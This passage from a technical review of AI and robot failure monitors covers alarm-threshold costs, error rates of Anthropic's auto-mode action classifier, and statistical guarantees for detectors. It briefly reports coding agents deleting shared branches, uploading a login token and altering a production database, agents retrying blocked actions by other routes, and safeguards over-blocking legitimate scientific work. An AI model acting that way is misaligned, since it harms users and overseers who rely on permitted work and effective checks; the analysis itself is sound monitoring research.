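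The weights also determine which classifier seems best. With a weight of 5 on misses, the language model Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted to judge each request, has the lowest weighted test error of 16 classifiers, 2.04%, compared with 2.64% for the selected probe. With a weight of 1, the probe's error is 0.88%, while Flash's is 1.32%, the eighth lowest of 15. Flash outputs only yes or no and has no threshold to adjust, so its answers are the same in both comparisons. Its weighted error fell only because misses counted for less, so errors calculated with different weights aren't comparable.

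Kramár and colleagues used another formula when they searched for better probes with AlphaEvolve, a Google system that improves programs by having a language model rewrite them. They multiplied false-alarm rates on ordinary traffic by 200 and miss rates by 4, with other multipliers for long requests and security questions, and scored each probe only by the largest result. Under this rule, a miss rate of 10% is as bad as a false-alarm rate of 0.2%, and lowering one rate doesn't improve the score while the other is larger after multiplication. They also tried firm limits on false alarms, but found the results confusing because a tiny change in the rate could move a probe across a limit.

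### A customer-service model in dollars

Munigety starts from money. A language model drafts replies to customers and addresses 2% of them to the wrong person. A monitor flags suspicious drafts for a senior employee to check. A missed error costs $50 and a false alarm costs $0.42, so r is 119. The expected cost per 1,000 drafts is

1,000 × (0.02 × FNR × $50 + 0.98 × FPR × $0.42).

Without a monitor, errors would cost $1,000 per 1,000 drafts. The best threshold, 15 on the monitor's own scale, reduces this to $8.96, with a detection rate of 99% and a false-alarm rate that rounds to zero. A stronger baseline is checking every draft, which we calculate would cost about $412 on the same formula. The formula leaves out the time spent on correct alarms. Including it would add about $8, nearly doubling the cost of the monitored system, but would hardly affect the choice of threshold, since r would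 fall only from 119 to 118.

In this model, the miss rate has 2.4 times the weight of the false-alarm rate, while in Google's formula it has a tenth of the false-alarm rate's weight. But if fewer than about one request in 1,200 is an attack, Google's weights imply that one miss costs more than 119 false alarms, the ratio in this model.

Munigety finds that the same threshold stays best for error rates from 0.5% to 10%. The best threshold depends on the error rate π and the cost ratio r only through (1 − π)/(πr), so this result also shows how far the assumed costs could change without changing the best threshold. With the error rate fixed at 2%, the threshold would stay best for any cost ratio from 29 to 648, which corresponds to a cost per missed error of about $12 to $272. At an error rate of 20%, it becomes cheaper to add a second monitor and check a draft if either one flags it. The same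 would be true at an error rate of 2% if each missed error cost about $610.

The threshold is this stable because the monitor separates the two kinds of test case almost perfectly. If they overlapped more, the best threshold would shift more as the cost ratio changed. For the detector with normal curves in our budget table, at a prevalence of 2%, raising the cost ratio from 29 to 648 would lower the miss rate at the best threshold from 4.8% to 0.6% and raise the false-alarm rate from 2.6% to 13.8%.

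A real monitor would probably separate the cases less well. Munigety's monitor reads the activations of GPT-2 small, a tiny model by current standards. The calibration tests measured whether the monitor could distinguish sentences that don't mention a given person from sentences in which that person receives something. Telling whether the model has confused two people in the same message is harder. Munigety acknowledges that the costs are assumed, not measured in a real business.

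Munigety's conclusion that, at very high cost ratios, the best system checks a draft only if both monitors flag it doesn't follow from the cost formula. Requiring both to agree can remove false alarms, but it can never reduce misses and may add some, so it becomes less attractive as the cost ratio puts more weight on misses.

### Error rates that developers publish

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives some of the most detailed figures for a deployed detector. In auto mode, a classifier replaces the user's approval and blocks actions that the user probably didn't authorise, such as deleting shared files. A fast filter first checks each action that isn't on a list of safe types. A slower second stage, which writes out its reasoning, then checks whatever the filter flags.

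| | False-alarm rate (10,000 real actions) | Miss rate (52 real unauthorised actions) | Miss rate (1,000 artificial data leaks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter only | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The 17% miss rate is uncertain because it is based on only 52 real unauthorised actions. If the classifier missed nine of them, the exact 95% confidence interval is 8% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the action as dangerous but wrongly classified it as approved by the user. For example, a user who asks the agent to clean up some proposed changes hasn't agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

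The second stage removes 8.1 percentage points of false alarms and adds 10.4 points of misses. If one action in 1,000 is unauthorised, the second stage is worthwhile as long as a miss is less than about 780 times as bad as a false alarm. A blocked action usually leads only to a retry, because the agent learns why the classifier blocked it and looks for another way. Losing a production database is surely worse than 780 retries. That comparison favours the fast filter alone, but it leaves out the added harm when false alarms accumulate. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the agent stops and asks the user, and the fast filter alone would typically reach 20 after about 235 harmless actions.

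In the study with paid testers, auto mode missed 11% of the dangerous commands. Anthropic also had the AI safety company Apollo Research test the classifier on artificial attacks, and the miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after changes to the classifier. The announcement doesn't include a new false-alarm rate, so it isn't clear whether the classifier improved or just became stricter.

Miss rates also depend on how difficult the cases are. BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* describes an outside test that deliberately placed authorised and unauthorised targets close together. The classifier missed 115 of 142 unauthorised actions (81%) and blocked 22 of 111 authorised ones (20%). These rates are weak evidence about ordinary use, but they suggest that the classifier is unreliable when an instruction is ambiguous.

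Developers of chat filters tend to publish the share of traffic affected. Cunningham and colleagues set their filter's threshold to flag 0.1% of WildChat, a collection of real conversations. This limits the number of alarms without estimating how much harm a miss does. In a two-stage version, they set the first threshold to catch the vast majority of known attacks, because a false alarm there only triggers a second check. About 10% of traffic reached the second stage.

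Claude Fable 5 was allowed a much higher rate of false alarms. *It blocked us at 'hello'* (Claburn, 2026) quotes Anthropic's estimate that the model's safeguards trigger in less than 5% of sessions on average. If the figure was close to 5% and one session in 1,000 involved a dangerous request, about 98% of the sessions that triggered the safeguards were harmless. Anthropic later wrote that a request has to look clearly safe to get through, and that it made this safety margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier release.

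### What the errors have cost users

A false alarm does less harm if the system has a good fallback. Fable 5's fallback model gives many users a weaker answer instead of a refusal. But the harm is very uneven. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports results from the testing company Vals AI, which ran Fable 5 with this fallback. Counting the flagged requests as failures lowered the model's overall score only from 75.14% to 74.92%, but its score on a test of graduate-level science questions fell steeply from 93.18%. False alarms can therefore look negligible on average while making the model nearly useless to some scientists.

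Users can work around a false alarm if they know about it. Fable 5's safeguards for work on advanced language models were at first invisible, so a researcher who got a poor answer couldn't tell whether a safeguard had caused it. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff", decided to make these safeguards visible, and warned that false alarms might become more frequent while it refined the classifiers.

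The cost of misses is harder to find in published figures. Anthropic's internal log includes incidents in which coding agents deleted branches of shared code, uploaded a login token to an internal computing cluster and tried to change a production database. Anthropic later analysed sessions that its safety systems had flagged. A serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 2.4% of the flagged sessions in auto mode and 6.3% of those in which users approved actions themselves. These percentages cover only flagged sessions and rely on a language model's judgement of severity, so they don't measure how often such harm occurs in ordinary use.

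### When the costs are uncertain

An operator can choose a single cost ratio without knowing exactly what each error will cost, because minimising expected cost requires only the average cost of a miss and of a false alarm. Suppose a false alarm costs $1, and a miss is equally likely to cost $10 or $1,000. The average miss costs $505, so the operator should use r = 505. The operator should average the costs before dividing. Averaging the cost of a false alarm as a fraction of the cost of a miss (0.1 and 0.001) would give 0.0505, which corresponds to a ratio of only about 20.

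A developer comparing detectors before the costs are known can average their performance over a range of cost ratios. Let q be the true probability of failure in a case, p the detector's estimate, and t = 1/(1 + r) the alarm threshold. Scale the costs so that a false alarm costs t and a miss costs 1 − t, which keeps their ratio at r. An alarm then has an expected cost of t(1 − q), and no alarm has an expected cost of (1 − t)q. The difference is t − q. The detector makes the wrong decision only when t lies between p and q, and it then loses the distance between t and q. Averaging over thresholds with weights ω(t) gives

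loss = ∫ (t − q) ω(t) dt, from t = q to t = p.

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) uses this formula, which earlier work derived for a broad class of scoring rules. With equal weights for all thresholds, the loss is (p − q)²/2, so squared error is an average over cost ratios. This average suits rare failures poorly, because half of the thresholds are above 50% and apply only when a false alarm is worse than a miss.

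Parulekar and Liu instead set ω(t) to roughly t^(−α), which gives more weight to low thresholds, and so to high cost ratios. We calculated the loss for an estimate ten times too high and for one ten times too low. With α = 0, which is squared error, the high estimate has 100 times the loss of the low one. With α = 1.5, the two losses are equal. With α = 2, the low estimate has 4.8 times the loss of the high one.

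They then compared ways to estimate how often small language models produce a particular word, with true probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. When the loss penalised overestimates and underestimates roughly equally, their new method beat the strongest existing one on two of three models and nearly tied on the third. When the loss penalised underestimates much more, the existing method could do better, because it tended to overestimate. Averaging over cost ratios therefore still requires a judgement about which ratios matter most.

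### When losses vary in size

Some misses cost far more than others. If the detector can't tell which failures would be worst, the average is still the right cost to use, but a test may not reveal it. Suppose 999 misses in 1,000 are each as bad as ten false alarms, and one is as bad as a million. The average miss is then as bad as about 1,010 false alarms (r ≈ 1,010). A sample of 52 failures would contain no catastrophic one about 95% of the time, so an operator who estimated r from it would probably get 10 and set the alarm threshold at 9% instead of 0.1%. Operators therefore also need an estimate of the worst outcomes from other sources, such as accident records or expert judgement.

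Classifiers with the same expected loss can still differ in risk. Salako (2020), in *Loss-size and Reliability Trade-offs Amongst Diverse Redundant Binary Classifiers*, proves that among such classifiers, the one that is right most often also has the most variable losses. Its errors are all misses, which are rare but cause large losses.

For example, suppose a miss is as bad as 100 false alarms, and two detectors each cause an average loss equal to 0.5 false alarms per case. The first raises false alarms on half of all cases and never misses a failure. The second never raises a false alarm but misses a failure in 0.5% of all cases. Over 100 cases, the first detector causes a loss equal to about 50 false alarms, and at most 100. The second has a 61% chance of causing no loss and a 9% chance of causing a loss of 200 or more. An operator who couldn't survive a loss of 200 would prefer the first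 detector, even though it is wrong 100 times as often.

One reply is that the costs should already include this preference. If one large loss is worse for the operator than many small losses that add up to the same amount, a miss should count for more than 100 false alarms. With r = 200, the second detector has twice the cost of the first. This works when each miss does its harm separately, but less well when the harm depends on how many misses occur together, as when a company can survive one miss but not two in the same month.

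Salako suggests choosing at random between different classifiers for each case, and compares this to spreading money over several investments. The result can be a useful compromise between frequent small losses and rare large ones. But by our calculation, the variance of the loss per case is never lower than the weighted average of the individual classifiers' variances. Spreading money can bring the variance below that average because gains on one investment offset losses on another, whereas here only one classifier handles each case, so nothing offsets its error.

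An operator who can't accept a large loss may do better to limit the chance of any missed failure over a given period. The detector at the start of this section misses one failure per 100,000 cases on average. If misses occur independently, the chance of no misses is 37% in 100,000 cases and about one in 22,000 in a million cases. To have a 95% chance of no misses in a million cases, the operator would need to reduce the detector's miss rate from its current 10% to about 0.05%, however many false alarms that produced.

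## How can weighted training come with guaranteed error rates?

A developer can train a detector to minimise an upper limit on its error in new cases. This limit is the training error plus a penalty, and it holds with high probability if the new cases come from the same source as the training data. Farid and colleagues trained detectors this way for a drone and a robot arm, and derived separate limits for the miss rate and the false-alarm rate. Their limits on total error are less than three percentage points above the measured error. Limits on the miss rate are much looser, and become useless when failures are rare.

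### One run as one data point

The developer first draws N environments, such as obstacle layouts, independently from one distribution. The robot runs once in each under its existing control policy, and the developer records the camera images and whether the run failed. A detector's error on a run is 1 if it misclassifies the run as a whole and 0 otherwise. These errors are independent, so standard statistical theory applies to them.

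In *PAC-Bayes Control*, Majumdar, Farid and Sonar (2018) used the same idea to train control policies with a limit on their expected cost in new environments. Their method requires training the policy itself, whereas the later method leaves it unchanged, so a developer can add a detector to a robot that someone else has trained.

The certified error counts any alarm before the collision as a detection, even if it comes fewer than ten images ahead, which is too late for the drone to stop. The training loss favours earlier alarms by labelling each image with the outcome several images later, but the guarantee doesn't cover how early an alarm comes. A developer could include this in the guarantee by counting an alarm as a detection only if it comes at least ten images before the collision. The same theorem would apply, because it holds for any error measure that gives each run a value between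 0 and 1.

### A distribution over detectors

The guarantee comes from PAC-Bayes theory, which gives an upper limit on the error rates. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct". The limit holds with probability at least 1 − δ over the random choice of training data. With δ = 0.01, at most one training set in 100 would give a limit that is too low.

The theory applies to a probability distribution over detectors. For a neural network, each parameter gets a normal distribution with its own mean and spread, and the operator gets a detector by drawing all the parameters at random. The developer has to fix one such distribution, the prior, without using the N runs. Training on those runs then produces a second distribution, the posterior. With probability at least 1 − δ,

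expected error ≤ training error + R, where R = √((KL + ln(2√N/δ))/(2N)).

Both errors are averages over the posterior. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the posterior has moved from the prior and is 0 if they are identical. If the two have the same spread, each parameter's contribution to KL is half the square of its shift in standard deviations.

With 10,000 runs and δ = 0.01, R is 2.2 percentage points when the posterior equals the prior. In a network with a million parameters, moving each by 1% of a standard deviation gives a KL of 50 and raises R to 5.5 points. Moving each by 10% gives a KL of 5,000 and an R of 50 points. A network that starts from random parameters therefore has little chance of a useful guarantee. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also warns that a poor prior can make the limit meaningless even with plenty of data.

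Farid and colleagues avoid this by training the prior on separate runs. The full procedure is:

1. Train a network on one set of runs, and centre the prior on it.
2. Start the posterior at the prior.
3. Draw a network from the posterior, and calculate its loss on the second set of runs. The loss is a cross-entropy with an extra weight ω on missed failures.
4. Add the penalty R, and adjust the posterior's means and spreads to reduce the sum.
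5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the sum stops falling.
6. Draw many networks from the final posterior, count their actual errors on the second set, and calculate the limit.

The limit holds for every possible posterior at once, so it applies however the developer found this one. Weighted training can therefore come with a guarantee, because the weight ω influences which detector training produces and the theorem then limits that detector's error. A developer can try many weights and keep the best result with no loss of confidence, provided they all use the same prior. With ten priors, dividing δ by ten is enough, and this raises R only from 2.2 to 2.5 points.

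A bound on the average error over the posterior doesn't bound the error of any one network. If the average error is 10%, up to half of the networks could have an error of 20% or more. Farid and colleagues therefore draw a new network for each test environment in simulation. An operator who wants to install one fixed network needs a "disintegrated" bound. *PAC-Bayesian Bounds on Constrained f-Entropic Risk Measures* (Atbir, Cherfaoui and colleagues, 2025) gives one that replaces the KL divergence with a term for the specific network drawn.

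### Separate limits for misses and false alarms

A low total error still allows a high miss rate. For the drone flying among randomly placed obstacles, the detector is certified to err on at most 12.8% of flights. Only 25.3% of flights fail, so if every error were a miss, the miss rate could be as high as 51%. Farid and colleagues therefore prove Theorem 3 for the weighted sum of rates from the section on alarm rules, (1 − λ) × FNR + λ × FPR.

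The basic theorem requires the error on a run to depend only on that run and the detector. But the miss rate divides by the number of failures, so each miss in the training data adds 1/(N × observed share of failures) to it. One more failure anywhere in the data would make every miss add slightly less, so with the observed share in the formula, the error on a run would also depend on all the other runs.

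They solve this by replacing the observed shares with lower limits, which we write as L₁ for failures and L₀ for successes. These come from Bernstein's inequality, which limits how far an observed share is likely to be from the true one. If 25.3% of 10,000 runs fail and δ = 0.01, we calculate that L₁ is 22.1%. Dividing by this smaller number makes each miss count about 14% too much, so the result is conservative.

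A miss now has an error of (1 − λ)/L₁ and a false alarm an error of λ/L₀. These can be greater than 1, so Farid and colleagues divide them by

C = λ/L₀ + (1 − λ)/L₁,

apply the basic theorem, and multiply by C again. The penalty added to the weighted training error is then

(5/3) × √((1 − L) ln(2/δ)/(N × L)) + C × R,

where L is the smaller of L₀ and L₁. The first term allows for not knowing the true shares, and the second is the original penalty multiplied by C.

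Setting λ = 0 removes false alarms from the sum and gives a limit on the miss rate, with C = 1/L₁. Setting λ = 1 gives a limit on the false-alarm rate, with C = 1/L₀. The developer can calculate both for the same detector, whatever weight they used in training. They can use δ = 0.005 for each limit to have 99% confidence that both hold.

As printed, Farid and colleagues' theorem limits the error before the final multiplication by C. With λ = 0, this error is the share of all runs that are missed failures, but the proof also establishes the stronger result for the miss rate. They write that their error function avoids quantities that vary with the sample, but their appendix calculates the lower limits from the observed shares, which do vary. Calculating these limits from the runs used for the prior would solve this, and with thousands of failures it should change the result very little.

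### How rarity weakens the limit on misses

The table shows the two penalty terms for the miss rate with 10,000 runs, δ = 0.01 and a posterior equal to the prior. We used the true share of failures instead of its lower limit, which makes both terms slightly too small. The last column gives the penalty from a different bound, explained below, that uses only the failed runs.

| Share of runs that fail | Failures | First term (points) | Second term (points) | Bound from failures only (points) |
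|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25.3% | 2,530 | 6.6 | 8.8 | 4.4 |
| 5% | 500 | 17 | 45 | 10 |
| 1% | 100 | 38 | 223 | 20 |
| 0.1% | 10 | 121 | 2,225 | 60 |

A penalty of 100 points or more makes the limit meaningless, since no miss rate exceeds 100%. With 10,000 runs and a 1% failure rate, Theorem 3 therefore can't limit the miss rate. If 0.1% of runs fail, it would take about 3.4 million runs to bring the first term back to 6.6 points and about a billion to bring the second back to 8.8 points.

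The second term grows so fast because the basic theorem measures errors as a share of all runs. The theorem's penalty is 2.2% of all runs, which equals 8.8% of the failures if a quarter of the runs fail, but 22 times the number of failures if one run in 1,000 fails. The first term can be larger than necessary, because the proof assumes a training error of one half when deriving it. A detector with a training miss rate of 5% would need only a tenth of that term.

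Farid and colleagues write that their framework needs only a fixed number of examples of the rarer class to achieve a given limit. This is roughly true of the first term, since 3.4 million runs with a 0.1% failure rate contain about 3,400 failures, not much more than the original 2,530. It isn't true of the second term, for which a billion runs would contain a million failures.

A bound that treats each class separately does have this property. Failed runs are independent draws from the distribution of failures, so a developer can apply the basic theorem to them alone, with the number of failures in place of N. Atbir and colleagues prove such a bound for each group in the data as a step towards their main result, and we used it for the last column. At a failure rate of 0.1%, about 2.5 million runs would bring the penalty back to 4.4 points. Another version of the bound is tighter when error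 rates are low. With 2,530 failures and a training miss rate of 5%, it gives a limit of 7.2% instead of 9.4%.

The idea is older than the robot experiments. *PAC-Bayesian Generalization Bound on Confusion Matrix for Multi-Class Classification* (Morvant, Koço and Ralaivola, 2012) bounded a classifier's errors class by class, with a penalty that depends on the number of training examples in each class.

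With separate bounds, a developer can also collect failures and non-failures separately, for example by running a robot in places where it often crashes. The collected failures must then be representative of those in actual use, which is hard to check if failures in use are rare.

Atbir and colleagues' main result gives an upper limit on a weighted combination of the class errors. A setting, α, controls how far the weights can shift towards the class with the worst error. They trained small neural networks on four data sets with rare classes, including an oil-spill detection set with 4% of cases in the rare class. The values of α that gave the lowest limits didn't give the best F-score, a measure that combines precision and detection rate. A high α gives a low limit partly because it allows little extra weight on the worst class. The lowest limit is therefore a poor guide for choosing the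 weights.

### The drone and the arm in simulation

In the drone experiment, the control policy uses a depth image to pick one of several recorded manoeuvres. Farid and colleagues used 10,000 simulated flights to train the prior and another 10,000 for the posterior and its guarantee. They did this once with randomly placed obstacles and once with extra obstacles hidden behind others.

The arm has five steps to approach and grasp one of three mugs on a table. A run fails if the arm doesn't lift the mug or if the gripper hits it too hard beforehand. Farid and colleagues tested three versions of the control policy, saved at different stages of its training, with 5,000 runs for the prior and 5,000 for the posterior. We calculated the last column of the table, which shows the highest miss rate that the limit on total error allows.

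| Setting | Runs that fail | Limit on total error | Measured total error | Highest miss rate allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone, random obstacles | 25.3% | 12.8% | 10.1% | 51% |
| Drone, hidden obstacles | 51.4% | 15.4% | 12.5% | 30% |
| Arm, best policy | 12.4% | 8.7% | 5.8% | 70% |
| Arm, middle policy | 22.3% | 13.0% | 10.1% | 58% |
| Arm, weakest policy | 48.5% | 14.2% | 11.8% | 29% |

The arm's failure rates are those in the paper's table of results, and its text gives slightly lower ones (11.8%, 22.1% and 46.6%).

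All five limits hold in simulation and are close to the measured errors, but their usefulness depends on the setting. For the weakest arm policy, the detector's certified error is far below the 48.5% error of a detector that never raises an alarm. For the best policy, never raising an alarm gives an error of only 12.4%, so a certified error of 8.7% is a modest improvement.

Farid and colleagues also trained detectors with different weights on missed failures, for the drone and for the arm's middle policy. They plotted each detector's measured miss rate and false-alarm rate alongside the limits from Theorem 3. For the drone, they measured these rates on 20,000 further environments. As expected, a higher weight led to fewer misses and more false alarms. They describe the limits as strong and say the measured rates match them closely along the whole curve.

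By our calculation, the printed formula with δ = 0.01 adds a penalty to the miss rate of about 15 points for the drone among random obstacles and 24 points for the arm's middle policy, even when the posterior equals the prior. The drone's false-alarm rate has a smaller penalty, about 10 points, because successful flights are more common. If the limits use this formula, "closely" can't mean within a few points. An operator couldn't use Theorem 3 to certify a miss rate of a few percent from these data, however good the detector was.

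### The hardware trials

Farid and colleagues then ran 15 trials with a real drone in each setting and 30 with a real robot arm for each policy. The table gives their counts and our exact 95% one-sided upper limits for the miss rate.

| Setting | Failures | Missed | Miss rate could be as high as | False alarms among safe runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone, random obstacles | 2 | 0 | 78% | 1 of 13 |
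| Drone, hidden obstacles | 9 | 0 | 28% | 2 of 6 |
| Arm, best policy | 4 | 0 | 53% | 2 of 26 |
| Arm, middle policy | 7 | 1 | 52% | 3 of 23 |
| Arm, weakest policy | 12 | 1 | 34% | 3 of 18 |

Farid and colleagues stress that the drone never crashed because of a missed failure. This is weak evidence of a low miss rate, because only 11 of its 30 flights would have ended in a crash. It does show that the alarms on those 11 flights came early enough for the drone to stop, which the guarantee doesn't cover.

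The trials are also weak evidence about total error. In the random-obstacle trials, the detector made one error, and a detector that never raised an alarm would have made two. For the arm's middle policy, the observed error was 13.3% (four errors in 30 trials), slightly above the limit of 13.0%. Farid and colleagues suggest that this is due to the small number of trials or to differences between simulated and real camera images. The result is compatible with any true error rate from about 4% to 31%, so it neither confirms nor refutes the limit. The arm trials also used six sets of three mugs five times each, which makes them less informative than 30 independent trials.

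The guarantee applies only to the simulated distribution. The arm used a real camera, but the drone did not. Even on the real drone, the detector received depth images that software generated from obstacle positions measured by motion capture. The drone trials therefore tested whether the simulation matched the drone's real movements, but not whether the detector could cope with real camera images.

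### Comparison with an ordinary held-out test

A developer could instead train a detector on the first set of runs and test it on the second. *How good is PAC-Bayes at explaining generalisation?* (Picard-Weibel, Clerico and colleagues, 2025) argues that this train-and-test approach usually gives about the same guarantee as PAC-Bayes with a prior learned from part of the data, or a better one. A tight limit needs a prior with a small spread, which forces the posterior to stay close to it. Almost no learning then happens in the second stage, so the PAC-Bayes method becomes a complicated way to test the prior.

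The drone results fit this argument. If the training error was about the same as the measured error and δ was 0.01, the gap of 2.7 points for random obstacles implies a KL of only about 5. In a network with a million parameters, that KL corresponds to a typical shift of 0.3% of a standard deviation per parameter. Atbir and colleagues' experiments allowed even less learning. The posterior's spread was 0.001 and its learning rate was 0.00000001, so a parameter would need about 100,000 steps to move by one standard deviation, but they trained for only ten passes through small data sets.

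Suppose the first-stage network had an error of 10.1% on the second 10,000 flights, the same as the final detector's measured error. An ordinary test would then give an exact upper limit of 10.8% with 99% confidence, compared with 12.8% from PAC-Bayes. Correcting for choosing the best of 1,000 candidates on the same flights would raise this limit only to 11.5%.

The difference is greater for the miss rate. If a detector missed 10% of 2,530 held-out failures, an exact test would give an upper bound of 11.5% on its true miss rate. The upper bound from Theorem 3 would be at least 25%, and the one computed from failures alone would be about 14%.

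PAC-Bayes does better when the second stage learns something. Picard-Weibel and colleagues give an example with two predictors and 500 cases, in which one predictor is always right and the other is wrong half the time. A prior that weights them equally has an average error of 25%. The posterior favours the perfect predictor and has an upper limit on its error of 6.2% with 95% confidence, which is lower than any test of the prior could give. However, a developer who simply picked the perfect predictor and corrected for having two candidates would get a limit of 0.7%.

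The runs that train the prior usually don't count towards the guarantee, but newer methods are designed to waste less data. *Recursive PAC-Bayes* (2024) divides the data into several parts and updates the prior after each one. At each stage, it limits how far the new detector's error can exceed a fixed fraction of the previous detector's error. It then adds the same fraction of the previous limit to get a limit on the new detector's error, so every part of the data contributes to the final limit. *Deep Actor-Critics with Tight Risk Certificates* (2025) applies this approach to learned control policies.

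### Conditions for the guarantee

The guarantee holds only if new environments come from the same distribution as the training runs. A limit for randomly placed obstacles doesn't apply when someone hides extra obstacles behind them. The arm's simulated environments use 50 digital mugs with random sizes, colours and positions, so the guarantee covers new arrangements of those mugs but not new shapes. Farid and colleagues suggest extending the method to changed environments by using limits that hold across a range of distributions.

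They also note that their tasks are short. The theorem applies to runs of any length because each run counts as one data point, but longer runs take more time to collect.

Farid and colleagues acknowledge that rare failures are a problem for statistical methods in general. The best control policy they tested succeeded in about 87.5% of runs, and they write that meaningful guarantees for a policy that succeeds 99.9% of the time may need a very large number of training runs. Even an ordinary test needs 299 failures to certify a miss rate below 1%, and collecting that many from such a policy would take about 300,000 runs.

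## How can a threshold be chosen so that limits on both errors hold?

A developer with a finished detector can use held-out labelled cases to choose a certified threshold, which keeps an error rate below a stated limit with a stated level of confidence. With enough cases, the developer can always meet a limit on one error by moving the threshold so that the detector raises more or fewer alarms. They can meet limits on both errors only if the detector separates failures from non-failures well enough. Otherwise, they have to loosen a limit, leave some cases undecided or do without a certificate.

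### A cap on one error

Neyman–Pearson classification keeps one error rate below a cap and makes the other as low as possible. The section on alarm rules described it for an operator who limits false alarms, but it can cap the miss rate instead.

Tong, Feng and Li (2018), in *Neyman-Pearson classification algorithms and NP receiver operating characteristics*, gave a rule for setting the threshold from data, whatever kind of detector produces the scores. To cap the miss rate, the developer sorts n held-out failures from the lowest score to the highest and puts the threshold at the k-th lowest. The detector then misses every failure with a lower score. Its true miss rate exceeds the cap α only if fewer than k of the n held-out failures came from the lowest-scoring share α of all failures. The chance of that is

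Σ C(n, j) αʲ (1 − α)ⁿ⁻ʲ, summed from j = 0 to k − 1.

For 95% confidence, the developer uses the largest k for which this chance is at most 5%. The most cautious choice is k = 1, which puts the threshold at the lowest score and gives a chance of (1 − α)ⁿ. With a 5% cap, this chance is 5.1% for 58 failures and 4.8% for 59, so the rule needs at least 59 failures. With fewer, the only certified choice is to raise an alarm every time. With 100 failures, the detector may miss one of them, and with 500 it may miss 16, or 3.2%.

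These limits are the same as for a threshold fixed in advance that misses k − 1 failures. With 20 failures and the threshold at their lowest score, the limit is 13.9%. The argument above shows that this limit is valid for a threshold set this way, contrary to the section on trade-off curves. Choosing k after seeing how many false alarms each choice gives would invalidate the guarantee.

The rule limits only one of the two errors. *Neyman-Pearson Classification with Indecisions* (Rava and Gang, 2026) tested it on simulated scores from two normal distributions with means two standard deviations apart. We calculate that if one error is capped at 10% in this setup, the other can't be lower than about 24%. In the paper's simulation, the other error was above 10% in all 5,000 repetitions.

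### Guarantees on average and guarantees for most calibration sets

Conformal prediction, which Luo and colleagues applied to robot warnings in 2021, also sorts held-out scores, but it needs fewer failures because its guarantee is weaker. A new failure from the same source is equally likely to rank anywhere among the n held-out failures, so it scores below the k-th lowest with probability k/(n + 1). Using that k-th score as the threshold limits misses to 5% if k is at most 5% of n + 1, so 19 failures are enough, with k = 1.

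This 5% is an average over new failures and over all the calibration sets the developer might have drawn. With 19 failures and the threshold at the lowest score, the true miss rate is above 5% for 38% of calibration sets. The table shows our calculations for both rules with a 5% limit.

| Held-out failures | Conformal threshold | Chance that the miss rate exceeds 5% | Threshold for 95% confidence | Chance that the miss rate exceeds 5% |
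|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | lowest score | 38% | none | – |
| 59 | 3rd lowest | 43% | lowest score | 4.8% |
| 99 | 5th lowest | 45% | 2nd lowest | 3.9% |
| 499 | 25th lowest | 48% | 17th lowest | 3.5% |

With more data, the true miss rate at the conformal threshold exceeds the limit by less, though it is no less likely to exceed it. The standard deviation of the true miss rate falls from 4.8 percentage points with 19 failures to 1.0 with 499.

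Farid and colleagues demonstrate the difference on a toy problem. Their conformal detectors met a 5% limit on average, but error rates varied so much between training sets that many individual detectors broke it. A designer with only one data set therefore can't be sure that their detector meets the limit. PAC-Bayes bounds hold for most training sets, but their margin shrinks more slowly, in proportion to 1/√N, compared with 1/N for conformal prediction.

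Lowering a single threshold on a finished score is enough to reduce the share of bad detectors, as the table shows, although Farid and colleagues also write that reducing this share is hard in conformal prediction. A lower threshold causes more false alarms. With 99 failures, setting the threshold at the second-lowest score instead of the fifth-lowest reduces the average miss rate from 5% to 2%. If the scores follow normal curves three standard deviations apart, reducing the miss rate from 5% to 2% raises the false-alarm rate from 9% to 17%.

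An average guarantee may be enough for a manufacturer that calibrates 1,000 robots separately and cares about the total number of crashes, but someone who runs a single detector for years needs the stronger guarantee.

### Testing thresholds against both limits

A threshold low enough to limit misses may cause too many false alarms. Learn-then-Test, a method that Angelopoulos and colleagues proposed in 2021, can check thresholds against both limits. Podolinsky and colleagues apply it to VLA-TuG, a small network that reads the internal activations of a robot's control model and predicts failures:

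1. Before looking at the calibration data, fix a list of thresholds, a limit on the false-alarm rate and a minimum early detection rate, which counts only alarms at or before the failure time.
2. For each threshold, calculate how likely so few false alarms would be if the true false-alarm rate were exactly at its limit. Do the same for failures without an early alarm.
3. Take the larger of the two probabilities. The threshold passes if this is small enough.
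4. Among the thresholds that pass, choose the one with the highest early detection rate. If none passes, issue no certificate.

When a developer tests many thresholds, a bad one could pass by luck. One solution is to test them in a fixed order and stop at the first that fails. If each bad threshold has at most a 10% chance of passing its test, the chance of certifying any bad threshold across the whole sequence is also at most 10%, because the first bad one must pass before the developer tests any later one.

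A single sequence works well with one limit, because the developer can start from the safest threshold. With two limits, the lowest thresholds raise too many false alarms and the highest miss too many failures, so a sequence from either end would stop immediately. Podolinsky and colleagues therefore start 40 sequences at different points in a list of 181 thresholds. They divide the 10% allowance equally among the sequences, so a threshold passes only if the probability in step 3 is at most 0.25%.

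This test is hard to pass with their calibration sets, which contained 66 to 90 successful episodes and 92 to 120 failed ones. We calculate that with 80 successes and a 20% limit, a threshold can pass only if it raises at most six false alarms (7.5%). With a 10% limit, it can pass only if it raises none on 66 successes, or at most one on 90.

### Certificates for a robot arm

Podolinsky and colleagues tested these certificates in 14 runs on LIBERO-X, a set of simulated robot tasks such as stacking objects and pushing buttons. In each run, they trained and calibrated the detector on one group of tasks, then tested it on new episodes of those tasks and on unseen tasks. The unseen tasks were new individual tasks in three runs, new combinations of familiar elements in three, and a new skill in eight.

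They compared the method with two conformal ones, which limit only false alarms. Max-conformal calibration sets a constant threshold from the highest score in each successful episode, while functional conformal calibration uses a threshold that varies over the episode. The table shows how often each limit held. Percentages for Learn-then-Test cover only the certified runs. Each conformal column gives the result for familiar tasks first, then for unseen ones.

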